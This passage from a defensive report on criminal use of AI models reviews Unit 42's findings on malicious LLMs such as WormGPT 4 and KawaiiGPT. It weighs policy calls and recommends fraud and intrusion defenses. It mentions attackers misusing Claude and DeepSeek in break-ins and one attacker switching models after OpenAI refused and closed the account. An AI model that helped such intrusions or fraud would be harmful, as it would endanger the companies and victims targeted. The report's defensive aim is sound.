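The absence of traces leaves it uncertain whether attackers use these tools, but it isn't evidence that they do. Investigators have repeatedly found attackers' servers open to the internet, with chat logs or configuration files inside. Beginners presumably make such mistakes at least as often as experts, so if many of them used malicious LLMs in break-ins, investigators should have found some sign of it by now. This argument is weaker for fraud, because someone who uses a chat website may have no server to expose, and the seller would hold the records.

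One example in Unit 42's study of AI-related malware fits the beginners' side better. Of the 12 samples Unit 42 found on customers' computers, seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe an LLM helped to write. All seven dated from the first six days of January 2025, a pace that Unit 42 takes as a sign of AI assistance. The company's software detected every one that ran. Unit 42 does not identify the model, and the samples are older than both WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT.

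The evidence clearly suggests that attackers use mainstream models for large intrusions, but it is too thin to show which tools they use for petty fraud. The best way to find out would be to match a seller's chat records with known victims, which the police could do if they seized a service's servers.

### What Unit 42 asked of developers, governments and researchers

Unit 42 ended its November 2025 article with three calls for action.

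Unit 42 cited KawaiiGPT in recommending that developers be required to build in and test safeguards before release. The documented attacks are stronger evidence for this, because attackers misused Claude and DeepSeek. OpenAI's refusals and its closure of an account also suggest that safeguards can hinder an attacker. But that attacker carried on with another model, so one company's safeguards achieve less when its competitors don't match them. The case also shows the value of monitoring accounts after release, which Unit 42's recommendation leaves out.

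The recommendation that governments advance standards against the spread of malicious models and encourage practices such as regular security audits is too vague to test. Rules aimed at models built for crime would miss most of the attacks described here, because the models identified in them were legitimate products. Audits of mainstream models might do more, depending on what the auditors examined and whether anyone had to fix the problems they found.

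Researchers should work together internationally against the services that make money from malicious LLMs. This call has the best support, since Google closed the accounts it had linked to Xanthorox. Kaiser also wants AI companies, payment processors and hosting companies to cooperate, but warns that sellers keep several channels open, so the Telegram bot keeps running if a website closes. Action against sellers would also do little to stop free downloads or attackers who assemble their own tools.

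None of the three calls deals with stolen AI accounts. Companies that use AI and the providers that issue the accounts would have to do most of that work.

### Practical defenses

#### Bad grammar as a warning sign

Unit 42 and Rapid7 both say people should stop relying on poor grammar to recognize fraudulent messages. The advice is sound even if nobody ever uses WormGPT 4, because ordinary chatbots and translation programs also write fluent text. It is a mistake to trust a message because it is well written, although a badly written email from a bank is still suspicious.

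Pressure is a more useful sign, because urgent demands made readers suspicious in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. But a criminal can ask the tool for a calmer email, so staff need a procedure that does not depend on how a message sounds.

#### Checking payments through a second channel

A company can require employees to confirm any unusual payment or change of bank details through a different channel. If the request came by email, the employee calls the supplier on a number already in the company's records, never one given in the message. Rapid7 also recommends that more than one person approve such transfers.

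This is the strongest of the recommendations against business email compromise because it works no matter who or what wrote the message. The criminal must deceive two people or control two channels. Rapid7 gives no figures on how much fraud this prevents.

Kaiser says that current tools can imitate a voice from three seconds of audio. An incoming call from "the chief executive" therefore doesn't confirm anything, and the employee has to place the call instead.

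#### Watching behavior

Security software can look at what a program or user does instead of trying to identify who wrote the code. Unit 42's malware study supports this approach, since the 12 samples on customers' computers showed the same telltale signs as conventional malware. The evidence is limited and comes from a company that sells such software, but the principle is convincing because ransomware has to change files, whoever wrote it.

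Attacks that use agents leave some additional signs. After the ten-hour breach, Unit 42 advised defenders to watch for bursts of requests, simultaneous logins and sudden use of AI models by unexpected accounts. It also recommends automatic responses that cancel passwords, end sessions and isolate cloud accounts at the same time. The fastest quarter of intrusions reach exfiltration in 72 minutes, so a company that waits for an analyst to read an alert the next morning will often be too late to prevent it.

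Unit 42 does not discuss the risk that a false alarm could trigger an automatic response that locks employees out or stops a business process. Preventive controls avoid some of this risk. In the same breach, a rule that blocked unapproved changes to the company's code stopped the attacker from planting backdoors in its systems.

#### Protecting identities

Unit 42's case data strongly support better control of logins, since identity weaknesses played a material part in nearly 90 percent of its investigations. The company recommends login methods that a fake website cannot capture, and fewer accounts with permanent administrator rights. In a small example from the July operation, a login requirement on a web form defeated DeepSeek's second attack.

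Such measures do not protect companies completely. The flaw Google reported in May would have let criminals bypass two-factor login, so companies also have to install security updates quickly.

Rapid7 recommends that companies protect AI accounts and API keys like administrator passwords, with limited access, monitoring and a plan for responding if they are stolen. The cases support this advice, since the attacker in the ten-hour breach used the victim's AI services in the attack, and Google has seen attackers try to move from compromised AI software into the wider network. A spending limit and an alert for unusual use would also help against attackers who simply run up a victim's bill.
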